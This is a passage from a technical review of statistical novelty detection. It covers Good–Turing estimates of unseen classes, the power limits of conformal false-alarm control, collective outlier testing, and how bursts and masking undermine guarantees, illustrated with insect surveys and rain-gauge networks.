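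The event also has to be fixed in advance. "Belongs to none of the training classes" qualifies, because the training classes were settled before the inspection. If the event is instead "belongs to none of the classes in this sample", its count is zero by definition, so the zero is not evidence that unseen classes are rare. Colombi and colleagues correct for this in surveys that record only which classes are present in each sampling unit, such as a net. If at most M classes exist, then with 95% confidence every class missing from all n nets occurs in less than about ln(20M)/n of nets. For 1,000 possible species and 3,000 nets, the bound is 0.33%, compared with 0.1% for a single species chosen in advance. It applies to each missing species separately, and many of them together could be far more common. If the number of classes has no upper limit, n alone cannot give a useful bound, so Colombi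 and colleagues derive bounds that use the observed counts.

### Counting the classes seen once

The standard estimate of the missing mass, which covers all the unseen classes together, is named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / sample size.

Suppose scientists identify 1,000 random insects from a stream and find 40 species, 12 of which appear only once. The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. If they train a classifier on these 40 species and use it on new insects from the same stream, they should expect about 1.2% of the new insects to be aliens.

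This works because each insect in the sample can be treated as the next arrival after the other 999. For 12 of the 1,000 insects, no other insect in the sample belongs to the same species, so 1.2% of them would have been new. On average, the estimate from n items equals the missing mass of a sample of n − 1.

How well the number of classes seen once predicts the alien fraction depends on how the scientists assembled the training set. A set like BugID's, made by choosing nine kinds and photographing each many times, contains no class seen once, so the formula estimates an alien fraction of zero however many aliens the classifier will meet. Labelling errors can raise the estimate. Colombi and colleagues describe how copying errors in DNA sequencing produce large numbers of rare spurious types, and each one seen once adds to the estimate.

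Even when the sampling is sound, one of the confidence intervals in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) shrinks to the single value zero if no class appears exactly once in the sample. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned against that conclusion. There are upper bounds on the missing mass that hold with high probability, and *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) proves a new one for distributions over finitely many classes. The missing mass is therefore easier to bound than the alien fraction in an unlabelled mixture.

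When the missing mass is small, the error of an estimate should be judged relative to the missing mass itself. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when the missing mass is 20%, but it can double the estimate when the missing mass is 0.1%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator achieves arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

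Their proof uses classes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They keep the first class and split each later one into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the class's probability and the other three quarters. The estimator may be given all of this except which member of each pair is more probable.

Suppose that a sample contains every class up to the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond it. The missing mass then consists of the second member and all later pairs. The split pair has total probability T, and so do all the later pairs combined. The missing mass is therefore 1.75T if the missing member is the larger of the two, and 1.25T if it is the smaller. The same sample can arise in both cases, so any estimator must give the same estimate for both, although the true values differ by a factor of 7/5. Mossel and Ohannessian show that such samples occur with probability at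 least 0.0002 at sample sizes of 13, 26, 52 and so on, doubling each time. By choosing the order within each pair in turn, they build a single distribution on which a given estimator fails at all these sizes.

The theorem guarantees only a small failure, in which the relative error exceeds one in 10,000 with a probability of more than one in 10,000, though the researchers made no serious attempt to find the largest values for which this holds. It rules out estimates that become arbitrarily precise, but a rough estimate may still be possible. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the Good–Turing estimate on a uniform distribution and on one with geometrically shrinking probabilities, and the estimate followed the true missing mass closely in both. This is consistent with the theorem because a curve can look accurate on a plot while its relative error stays large near zero.

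### Which tails make the missing mass learnable

The relative accuracy of the Good–Turing estimate depends on how quickly the class probabilities shrink. If the expected number of classes seen once grows without limit as the sample grows, its relative error tends to zero. This holds for power laws, in which there are always many more rare classes to find, and for some distributions with thinner tails. It fails when each class is half as likely as the one before. The expected number of classes seen once then stays at about 1.4, so the estimate from a million items is typically zero, one, two or three millionths.

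Knowing the shape of the tail also helps. If every class is less likely than the previous one by the same unknown factor, the user can estimate that factor from the whole sample and use it to calculate the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this works where the Good–Turing estimate fails. But the user has to know the shape of the whole tail, including the part not seen in the sample.

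The number of classes seen once gives a rough idea of how precise the missing-mass estimate is. With 12 such classes, the relative error is typically 30 to 40%, and with 100 it is 10 to 15%. At a missing mass of 0.001, finding 100 of them takes about 100,000 labelled items, compared with 300,000 for a tight bound by inspection. However, the result is an estimate, and the user would have to add a margin before treating it as an upper bound.

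### Testing whether the next item is new

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, turn the Good–Turing estimate into a guarantee about the next item. The conformal p-values used for false-alarm control test whether an item is nominal, so a small value suggests an alien. Theirs test whether an item belongs to a new class, so a small value suggests a known class. With M₁ classes seen once among n labelled items, the simplest version is

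p = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

For the 1,000 insects, this is 13/1,001, or 1.3%. If the next insect belongs to a new species, the enlarged sample has 13 species seen once, including the new one. If the insects are exchangeable, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to have come last, so the probability that the last insect is the only one of its species equals the share of such insects in the enlarged sample. Therefore, if the user rules out a new class only when p is at most 2%, the probability that an item is new and the user rules this out is at most 2%.

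This version gives every incoming item the same p-value. A second version counts only those classes seen once whose member looks at least as familiar as the incoming item. If three of the 12 classes qualify, p is 4/1,001, and if none do, it is 1/1,001. The guarantee holds for both versions, but the second recognises known classes more often.

Xie and colleagues use these p-values to repair *prediction sets*, which are lists of possible labels meant to include the true one with, say, 90% probability. Standard methods build the lists from labels already seen, so they always miss a new class. In one example with 100 labelled items, the next label is new half the time, so the lists include the true label at most 50% of the time. Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the list, a symbol for all unseen classes, unless the p-value is small enough to rule them out.

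They tested it on synthetic data with 2,000 labelled items, varying the probability of a new label from about 0.6% to 43%. The standard method's coverage fell below 90% as new labels became common, while the new method's stayed at or near 90%. A second test used 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a coverage target of 80%. The standard method missed the target with the smaller samples, when many people in the test images were new, while the new method met it at every sample size. The version that performed best adjusts its settings to the data. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, and some settings are supported only by experiments.

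The guarantee offers little protection against missing rare aliens, because it limits misses as a share of all items. At α = 0.001, even standard prediction sets lose at most 0.1 percentage points of coverage. In the experiments where new labels were rarest, the method never used the joker and missed every new class, while overall coverage remained valid.

Exchangeability also restricts what "new" can mean. The next item must be drawn from the same source as the labelled ones, so its class is new only because the sample happened to miss it. For example, a species may have been in the stream all along but been too scarce to appear among the first 1,000 insects. The assumption fails if a species invades the stream a year later, or if one that was scarce during sampling has since multiplied. Xie and colleagues leave such shifts to future work and suggest that reweighting the data might deal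 with some of them.

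## Why can false-alarm control find nothing when a batch holds few aliens?

A rule that never raises an alarm satisfies every FDR target, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even when the Benjamini–Hochberg rule finds nothing, as it often does in batches with few aliens. Hennhöfer and Preisach work out when this happens by measuring the rule's *power*, which is its recall averaged over many calibration sets and batches.

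### The smallest possible p-value

An insect that outscores all n calibration insects gets a p-value of 1/(n + 1), and no insect can get a lower one, however strange it looks. With an FDR target of 10% and a batch of m items, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the kth smallest p-value is 0.1 × k/m. So the rule can raise k alarms only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1 × k/m, or k ≥ 10m/(n + 1).

Hennhöfer and Preisach use 1,000 calibration items and a batch of 1,000. The right-hand side is then 9.99, so the rule raises either at least ten alarms or none. Suppose the detector is perfect, so every alien outscores every nominal item. If the batch holds ten aliens, each has a p-value of 1/1,001, just under the tenth limit of 0.001, and the rule finds them all. If the batch holds only five, each p-value is still 1/1,001, about twice the fifth limit of 0.0005, and the power drops to 0.031.

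The power is slightly above zero because nominal items can count toward the number of high scores the rule needs. The rule detects all five aliens if at least five nominal items in the batch also score higher than the whole calibration set. The batch and the calibration set contain almost the same number of nominal items, so each of the five highest nominal scores is about equally likely to come from either. The probability that all five come from the batch is about (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. In that case at least half of the rule's alarms are false, and in other cases it almost always detects nothing.

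The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column gives the size of the smallest calibration set with which a perfect detector always finds every alien.

| Aliens in a batch of 1,000 | Power with 1,000 calibration items | Calibration items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 999 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1,999 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4,999 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9,999 |

With one alien in the batch, k is 1, so n must be at least 9,999. A target of 1% would raise the requirement to 99,999 calibration items. A larger batch with the same α does not change the requirement, because the number of aliens grows in proportion.

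Enlarging the calibration set by too little can reduce power. With five aliens, power falls from 3.1% at 1,000 calibration items to 2.4% at 1,100, because detection still requires five nominal items to outscore the whole calibration set, which is less likely when the set is larger. Power is 33% at 1,998 items and 100% at 1,999.

At α = 0.001, a perfect detector requires at least 9,999 calibration items. This is far fewer than the 3.5 billion items per sample in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, but their theorem covers every detector.

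One alternative procedure replaces the lowest possible p-value with a random number between 0 and 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration items, a lone alien then passes its limit of 0.0001 about 10% of the time, but only by chance. Another procedure estimates the nominal share of the batch and loosens the limits accordingly. This usually helps little when aliens are rare, because the nominal share is already close to one.

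### Why detectors with equal AUROC differ in power

Real detectors give some nominal items higher scores than some aliens. The *AUROC*, a common measure of detector quality, is the probability that a random alien scores higher than a random nominal item. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a useless one. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated detectors by drawing nominal and alien scores from two overlapping bell curves, again with 1,000 calibration items, batches of 1,000 and a 10% target.

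| Aliens in the batch | Power, perfect detector | Power, AUROC 0.99 | Power, AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 43.1% | 4.1% |

At an AUROC of 0.95, the rule misses about 96% of the aliens on average, even when there are 20 of them. Power also varies widely between calibration sets of the same size. With 20 aliens and an AUROC of 0.99, it was below 9.6% for the worst tenth of the calibration sets and above 70.5% for the best tenth. More calibration data helps up to a point. With five aliens and the same AUROC, power was 18.0% with 2,500 calibration items and only 44.5% even with perfect knowledge of the nominal scores.

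Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different power. The researchers simulated two such detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.90, on batches in which 5% of items were aliens. The two middle rows of the table follow from the simulated score distributions.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Aliens that outscore 99.5% of nominal items | 4.4% | 55.5% |
| Aliens that score below the nominal median | 0.2% | 7.4% |
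| Power | 0.02% | 49.5% |

Detector A gives nearly all aliens fairly high scores, but few extreme ones. Detector B gives most aliens extreme scores but scores some others far too low. These differences cancel out in the AUROC, which averages over the whole range of scores. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, however, uses only the extreme end. With 50 aliens in a batch of 1,000, the limit for the 50th p-value is 0.005, so the result depends on how many aliens outscore 99.5% of nominal items.

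The required separation increases as aliens become rarer. If at most a tenth of alarms may be false, true alarms must outnumber false ones by nine to one. At α = 0.05 there are 19 nominal items for every alien, so an alien has to be about 9 × 19 = 171 times as likely as a nominal item to raise an alarm. The exact figure for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule in large batches is

1 + 9/α,

which is 181 at α = 0.05 and 9,001 at α = 0.001. For detector A, the ratio never exceeds nine at any threshold. Detector B can reach 9,001, but only at a threshold that about one nominal item in 28,000 exceeds, where its recall is 32%.

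### Results on real data

Hennhöfer and Preisach then ran three detectors on eight standard data sets, with five aliens in each batch of 100. They chose data sets on which the detectors could be expected to find something. For each data set, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC. *Tail recall* is the share of aliens that score higher than 99.5% of nominal items.

| Data set | AUROC | Tail recall | Power, 100 calibration items | Power, 2,000 calibration items |
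|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 95.8% |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Annthyroid | 0.939 | 25.2% | 1.0% | 12.1% |
| Mammography | 0.884 | 17.8% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| Magic Gamma | 0.779 | 21.2% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

With 100 calibration items, even a perfect detector would have a power of only 2.6%. With 2,000, the smallest possible p-value no longer limits power, which then depends on the quality of the detector. Across all 24 pairs of detector and data set, power had a rank correlation of 0.92 with tail recall and 0.43 with AUROC. Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 changed power by at most 3.3 percentage points, whereas using a different detector on PageBlocks raised it from 3.2% to 25.0%. But a user needs labelled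 aliens to measure tail recall, and those may not resemble the aliens that turn up later.

An alien is also harder to find in a larger batch. In another test, the researchers put one alien in a batch of ten and then added 90 nominal items. The alien's p-value stayed the same, but the median probability of finding it fell from 22–33% to 4–9%, depending on the detector. Small batches therefore make an alien easier to find, but the 10% target then applies to each batch separately, including those with no aliens.

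A stricter guarantee reduces power further. The ordinary FDR guarantee averages over calibration sets, and in these data the FDR was above 10% for a median of 37% of individual sets. The researchers also tried an adjustment that keeps the FDR below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 2,000 calibration items, it reduced median power from 10.3% to 0.7%.

### From 20% aliens to 10%

Newer methods have more power, but they also lose most of it as aliens become less common. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for items that are unusual only in their context, such as a number of bicycle rentals that is normal at 8 a.m. but odd at 3 a.m. Their method gives more weight to items from similar contexts and uses both the calibration set and the unlabelled batch to learn what is normal in each context.

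The test used synthetic data with 500 calibration items, batches of 1,000 and an FDR target of 20%. The table compares the method's power with that of an earlier localized method and standard conformal p-values.

| α | New method | Earlier localized method | Standard p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75.5% | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| 0.15 | 46.7% | 34.1% | 26.1% |
| 0.10 | 11.6% | 4.6% | 6.9% |

Halving α cut the new method's power to less than a sixth. With a different anomaly score, its power fell from 83.9% to 25.5%, and the power of standard p-values fell from 72.7% to 13.6%.

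The drop probably comes from overlap between alien and nominal scores. For standard p-values and a 20% target, an alien has to be 21 times as likely as a nominal item to raise an alarm at α = 0.20, and 41 times as likely at α = 0.10. The smallest p-value does not explain the drop, because with these settings the Benjamini–Hochberg rule can raise as few as ten alarms, and every batch held about 100 aliens or more.

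Even 10% is far from rare. At α = 0.001, the ratio would have to be 4,001.

### Testing the whole batch

If no single item stands out, the batch as a whole still might. Two hundred insects that each look slightly odd can be strong evidence of aliens, even if none of them would raise an alarm alone. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, present a method called ACODE that tests for aliens collectively and gives a lower bound on their number. With one detector and one test, it works as follows:

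1. Score the calibration items and the batch with the same detector.
2. Rank all the scores together. If the batch holds no aliens, its ranks are a random selection, so an unusually high total is evidence of aliens. This is the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test.
3. Apply the test to every subset of the batch and find the largest subset that it does not reject. This is called closed testing.
4. Subtract the size of that subset from the size of the batch. The result is the lower bound.

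The bound is valid because one of the subsets consists of exactly the nominal items in the batch. A test at the 10% level wrongly rejects that subset at most 10% of the time. When the test doesn't reject it, the largest unrejected subset is at least as large as the set of nominal items, so the batch holds at least as many aliens as the bound states. A large batch has too many subsets to test them all, but the lowest-scoring subset of each size is the hardest to reject, so testing only those is enough to compute the bound.

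Magnani and colleagues illustrate the method with seven calibration scores and five new ones:

- Calibration: 5.42, 5.86, 6.16, 6.55, 6.80, 7.00, 7.11
- New: 6.51, 7.56, 7.61, 7.84, 11.50

Four of the new scores are higher than all the calibration scores, but with seven calibration items the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, so no item is significant at the 5% level. The rank test, however, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015, because only 12 of the 792 ways to assign five of the twelve ranks to the new items give a total at least this high. The p-value is 0.036 without the highest score and 0.092 without the two highest. The largest unrejected subset therefore has three items, so at least two of the five are aliens, with 95% confidence.

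The best detector and test vary between data sets, but trying many combinations and reporting the most impressive result would invalidate the guarantee. ACODE instead chooses the combination in a trial run, which mixes the calibration items into the batch and compares the mixture with a separate set of nominal items. The choice cannot depend on which items came from the batch, so the final test remains valid.

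### The particle-collision experiment

Magnani and colleagues applied ACODE to simulated particle collisions from a 2020 contest. The nominal items were ordinary background events, and the aliens were events with a two-pronged signature. Each batch held 10,000 events, and the calibration set held 1,000. ACODE chose among six detectors and five tests, at the 10% level.

The last column gives results for the Simes test, one of the five. This test rejects a batch exactly when the Benjamini–Hochberg rule would raise at least one alarm, so the column shows how often that rule would find anything. With 1,000 calibration events, the rule raises either no alarms or at least 100.

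| Aliens among 10,000 events | Median lower bound | Batches in which ACODE detected aliens | Batches in which the Simes test did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 16% | 0% |
| 500 | 68 | 69% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 624 | 98% | 54% |
| 1,500 | 1,094 | 100% | 88% |

The 5% in the top row is the batch test's false positive rate, which is within the permitted 10%. Simply picking the most favourable combination raised this rate to 47%.

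At α = 0.05, collective testing detected aliens in 69% of batches instead of 4%. At α = 0.02, it detected them in only 16%, and the typical bound was zero.

The rank test can detect much rarer aliens only with enormous samples, because the required size grows as 1/α², as it does for the recall guarantee. Even with a perfect detector, each sample would need about 4.4 million items for a 90% chance of detecting aliens at α = 0.001. The rank test is useful for many weak signals, but tests based on the smallest p-values are better for a few strong ones.

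Other batch tests can do better when the aliens resemble each other. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, look for small regions of the data where the batch has more items than expected from a nominal reference sample. They added pictures of striped textures to photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At α = 0.01 and a false positive rate of 5%, their test detected the aliens in 46% of trials, while methods that look for items far from the nominal data detected them in less than 20%. They also mixed AI-generated lines into Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and the test detected them almost every time at α = 0.05. Many of the generated lines began with the same few words, which made them easier to detect as a group.

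### Counting aliens without identifying them

With a lower bound of 624, the insect scientists would know that their classifier had put at least 624 insects into the wrong species, but not which insects to examine or which species counts to correct.

Closed testing can narrow the search because it also gives a lower bound on the number of aliens in any group within the batch. In the example with five new scores, the bound is two for the four highest scores, one for the three highest and zero for the two highest. All these bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so a scientist may choose a group after seeing the scores.

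The test of Grosso and colleagues also gives each item a score that helps locate the suspicious region. On the ImageNet photographs, one cut-off on this score selected 92.5% of the aliens and 1.1% of the nominal items. If 1% of a batch were aliens, more than half of the selected items would still be nominal. The test's 5% false positive rate applies to whole batches, so it does not limit the proportion of selected items that are nominal.

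The count also cannot replace the upper bound on α that the recall guarantee requires, because dividing Magnani and colleagues' bound by the batch size gives only a lower bound on the alien fraction in that batch. A result of zero is compatible with hundreds of aliens. A positive result can be misleading if the nominal items have changed. If the laboratory's lamp dims slightly after the calibration photographs are taken, every new insect may score a little higher, and the rank test can combine these small shifts into apparent evidence of aliens.

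## What happens to a guarantee against misses when aliens arrive in bursts?

Bursts violate the recall guarantee's assumption that the items in the mixture sample are independent. Suppose a flood washes 20 larvae of an unfamiliar species into one net. Because the larvae look alike, a detector will probably catch nearly all or miss nearly all of them. After the first few, each larva adds little information about how well the detector detects aliens in general.

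Known classes cluster too. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) points out that a self-driving car meets mostly other cars on a highway, but many more pedestrians and bicycles downtown. An unfamiliar kind of vehicle might likewise appear many times in one district and nowhere else.

### How much a burst is worth

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they measure the lost information with the *design effect*. Suppose aliens arrive in bursts of b, and let ρ be the correlation between whether the detector misses one alien and whether it misses another from the same burst. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the detector catches or misses each burst as a whole.

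If the outcome for one alien has variance v, the number of misses in a burst has variance bv + b(b − 1)ρv, because each of the b(b − 1) ordered pairs of aliens adds ρv. For independent aliens the variance would be only bv. Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

If 100 aliens arrive in five bursts of 20, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 100 aliens therefore provide as much information as 100/10.5, or about 9.5, independent ones. The table shows how this affects an estimate of the miss rate when the true rate is 5%.

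| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent aliens | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34.5 | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 9.7 points |

Larger bursts hardly help, because b divided by the design effect never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a burst of any size counts as at most two independent aliens. Bursts of unequal size count for even less. If one burst brings 80 of the 100 aliens and four others bring five each, the burst size averaged over aliens is 65. Substituting 65 for b gives a design effect of 33, so the 100 aliens count as about three independent ones.

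Bursts also make the number of aliens in the mixture sample vary more. Suppose α is 0.01 in the long run and the sample has 10,000 items. If aliens arrive independently, the sample will nearly always contain between 80 and 120 of them. If they instead arrive in bursts of 20 at random times, the sample will contain five bursts on average, but about a quarter of samples will contain seven or more (at least 140 aliens) and about a quarter will contain three or fewer (at most 60).

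A user who correctly enters 0.01 gets a bad threshold in both cases, even with a perfect detector. With seven bursts, the sample holds 140 aliens, but the algorithm allows for only 100. It counts the 40 lowest-scoring aliens as nominal and accepts five more misses because its target recall is 95%. The threshold therefore misses 45 of the 140 aliens, for a recall of 68%. With three bursts, 0.01 overstates the share of aliens in the sample, and the false positive rate is 87.5%, ignoring noise in the nominal scores.

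### Sampling periods without a burst

A mixture sample may also contain no burst. If bursts come at random, twice a year on average, a three-month window contains 0.5 bursts on average, and the probability that it contains none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

Collecting more insects during the same three months doesn't help. The rule of three assumes independent items, but if aliens come only in bursts, the length of the collection period matters more than the number of insects. Three months without an alien show only that bursts come fewer than about 12 times a year, whether the scientists examined 3,000 insects or three million.

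A window that does contain a burst gives too high a value of α. One burst in three months is twice the average rate. If all bursts are the same size, a three-month window therefore shows either no aliens or at least double their long-run share, so it never gives the right value of α.

Seasonal bursts are less random but can be easier to miss. A team that samples only in July will never see a species that hatches in October, no matter how many years it continues.

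### Average recall and recall per class

Suppose a mixture sample contains 100 aliens, of which 96 belong to one species that arrived in a single burst and four belong to another. A threshold that catches the 96 and misses the four has a recall of 96%, which exceeds a target of 95% even though the threshold detects none of the second species.

This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem, which covers only average recall over one fixed alien distribution. A common class can outweigh several rare ones in that average. If the next month's aliens all belong to the second species, the detector misses them all.

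Bursts make this more likely because they give a large weight to whichever class happened to arrive during sampling. The second species might be just as common over ten years but have had its burst in a different season. The algorithm uses unlabelled scores, so it can't warn the user that a single species supplied nearly all the evidence.

### Aliens that hide one another

In the examples so far, an alien's score has depended only on the alien itself. Many detectors instead compare each item with the other items in the same unlabelled data, so a burst can lower its own members' scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) explains that tightly clustered anomalies form a dense region, so detectors that look for sparse regions can miss them. Researchers call this *masking*.

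Isolation Forest, the detector in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, is also vulnerable to masking. In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the average number of random splits the detector needs to isolate an item when the data lie on a line. Fewer splits mean a higher anomaly score. For a lone alien 50 units beyond one end of a row of 100 nominal items spaced one unit apart, the formula gives an average of 2.1 splits.

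If there are ten aliens there instead, also one unit apart, an alien in the middle of the group takes 6.3 splits to isolate, still fewer than the 9.6 for an item in the middle of the nominal range. But the nominal item at the far end takes only 5.6, so it looks more anomalous than most of the aliens. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for Isolation Forest to detect every member of such a group, the gap between the group and the nominal items has to grow as the square of the group's size. Their proof covers only data on a line, and they show that the formula does not hold in two dimensions.

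Masking is more severe in detectors based on nearest neighbours. A common one scores each item by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. With k = 5, an alien in the middle of the group of ten has all five neighbours inside the group. It scores 1.8, the same as a typical nominal item. With k = 20, the alien scores 34 and the nominal item 5.5, so the group is easy to detect. The user therefore has to choose a k larger than the burst without knowing the burst's size in advance. But if k is too large, the detector can miss a lone alien that lies closer to the nominal items.

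Other detectors have the same weakness. In an example in *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020), a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the bulk of the data, left a small distant cluster out of its top-ranked anomalies. By the detector's measure, the cluster's members were more similar to the rest of the data than many items at the edges of the normal groups were.

Some methods look for small clusters directly. *McCatch* (Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos, 2024) counts each item's neighbours within a growing radius. For a member of a small, isolated cluster, the count rises to the size of the cluster and then stays level until the radius reaches the rest of the data. A long level stretch at a low count therefore reveals a small group far from everything else. In a log of 222,000 network connections, the method found a cluster of 30 confirmed denial-of-service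 attacks.

These methods need a limit on the size of a suspicious cluster, because a large one might be an ordinary class. They therefore treat a burst of aliens above the limit as normal. Sánchez Vinces and colleagues set the limit at 10% of the data by default. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) treats any cluster of k or more items as typical, and uses a k of 10 in its examples.

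Liu and colleagues avoid masking in their synthetic experiments by building the Isolation Forest from clean data only, so an alien's score does not depend on how many similar aliens arrive with it. This protection disappears if the user refits the detector to recent unlabelled data, because any burst in that data then counts as part of the normal data it learns from.

Gong and colleagues tested classifiers that adjust to incoming images, and most existing methods made many more errors when similar images arrived together. Their own method keeps a small memory balanced across time and predicted classes. Its error rate on one set of corrupted images was 21.1% for clustered streams and 17.6% for independent ones. These experiments concerned known classes, not the detection of aliens. Balancing by predicted class would do less for aliens, because the classifier assigns them to known classes.

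Training on clean data also doesn't help when the new class lies inside the nominal range. Grosso and colleagues discuss ECOD, a detector that scores items by how far out they lie in the tails of the nominal data. Even when ECOD learns from nominal data alone, it would miss nearly every member of a dense group near the centre, however many arrived.

### Blocked rain gauges

Faults that cluster in space can hide one another in a similar way when a detector judges each item by neighbours that may have the same problem. Tematelewo (2024) studied this in networks of rain gauges in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, an Oregon State University dissertation. The faults were simulated sensor failures, not new classes, so the results don't directly measure recall on unfamiliar species.

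A rain gauge blocked by debris reads zero. Zero is also the most common correct reading, so a detector has to compare each gauge with others nearby. Tematelewo used a year of carefully checked readings from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, and replaced some stations' readings with zeros from a chosen day until the end of the year. In some runs, the blocked gauges were scattered at random. In others, a group of neighbouring gauges failed on the same day, as they might after a dust storm. These clusters were either surrounded by working gauges or at the edge of the network.

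The study compared four existing methods:

- The median filter raises an alarm if a gauge reports zero on several days when the median of its neighbours is above zero.
- The nearest-neighbour model predicts a gauge's rainfall from up to five of the closest stations. The African network that supplied the Kenyan data already uses it.
- Kernel regression predicts rainfall from a weighted average of all stations, with more weight on closer ones.
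- The Gaussian model uses the historical correlations among all stations.

Faulty neighbours make each other look normal, and the median filter is the clearest example. Once more than half of a blocked gauge's neighbours are also blocked, their median is zero, so the filter treats rainy days as dry and does not flag the gauge. In the other methods, the blocked neighbours pull the predicted rainfall towards the zero that the blocked gauge reports.

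Tematelewo therefore developed methods that assess all the gauges together. The two most successful use *joint inference*, which works as follows:

1. Start by trusting every gauge fully.
2. Predict each gauge's reading from the others, giving more weight to those with more trust.
3. Reduce the trust in any gauge whose reading is far from its prediction.
4. Repeat until the levels of trust settle.

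Working gauges outside a cluster first reveal the blocked gauges on its border. As the border gauges lose influence, predictions for gauges deeper inside depend more on working gauges farther away, so the blocked gauges there become detectable too. One method adds this procedure to kernel regression and the other to the Gaussian model.

The table gives the average detection delay in days for Oklahoma, with settings that missed 5% of blocked gauges and kept the false alarm rate to 10% or less. A dash means no setting met these limits. The scattered faults affected 15% of the gauges.

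| Method | Scattered faults | Interior cluster of 4 | Interior cluster of 8 | Edge cluster of 4 | Edge cluster of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour model | 23 | 67 | – | 50 | – |
| Kernel regression | 63 | 88 | 74 | 43 | – |
| Gaussian model | 66 | 76 | 54 | 65 | 67 |
| Joint inference with kernel regression | 36 | 73 | 70 | – | – |
| Joint inference with Gaussian model | 44 | 71 | 42 | 47 | 50 |

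The nearest-neighbour model was the fastest on scattered faults but did not meet the limits for any cluster of six or more. In a cluster of six, all five of a gauge's closest neighbours can be blocked, so the model has no working gauge to compare it with. The median filter did not meet the limits for clusters of any size.

Interior clusters were less harmful than Tematelewo expected, because methods that use the whole network can still draw on data from distant stations. The Gaussian model even found an interior cluster of eight faster than it found scattered faults. Adding joint inference to the model cut the detection delay from 54 days to 42 for that cluster, and from 67 days to 50 for an edge cluster of eight.

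The repair was much less complete in Kenya, where the network is small and rain tends to be local. Even with a false alarm limit of 20%, the best method took 44 days on average to find a pair of blocked gauges at the edge and 74 days to find a group of three. No method met the limits for edge clusters of four or five. Joint inference relies on working gauges that receive similar rain, and an edge cluster may have too few of them nearby.

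The exact meaning of the limits is uncertain, because Tematelewo defines the false alarm rate in one chapter as the share of alarms that are false and in another as the share of working gauges that trigger an alarm. The differences between small and large clusters do not depend on which definition is used. Tematelewo recommends combining the methods by raising an alarm whenever the nearest-neighbour model does or joint inference finds a cluster.

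### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep each burst whole when splitting the data. In their benchmark experiments, Liu and colleagues split the mixture data at random into ten parts, set the threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth. With five bursts of 20 aliens, a random split would put members of nearly every burst in both the threshold-setting data and the test data. The test would then measure recall on bursts already used to set the threshold.

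A better test sets the threshold on four bursts and measures recall on the fifth, then repeats this for each burst in turn. A user who cannot tell which items are aliens can split by week or by site instead. But the test has only five independent outcomes, so even if the detector catches all five bursts, the user can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would catch at least 55% of future ones. Raising that lower bound to 95% takes 59 bursts without a miss.

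Using fewer items from each period can restore independence. If different days are independent, a mixture sample with one randomly chosen item per day satisfies the theorem's assumption. But at α = 0.1, with the tolerances used earlier, the theorem requires 315,000 items in each sample. At one item per day, collecting the mixture sample would take over 860 years at one site. With 1,000 sites it would take about ten months, provided that the sites are independent too, which they aren't if the same flood hits 50 of them on one day.

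Sampling for longer reduces the risk of missing every burst. If bursts arrive at random and average two a year, an 18-month window has a 95% chance of containing at least one, compared with 39% for a three-month window. Observing 59 bursts would take about 30 years. The nominal items and the aliens may change in that time, so older data may no longer represent the items the detector will be used on.

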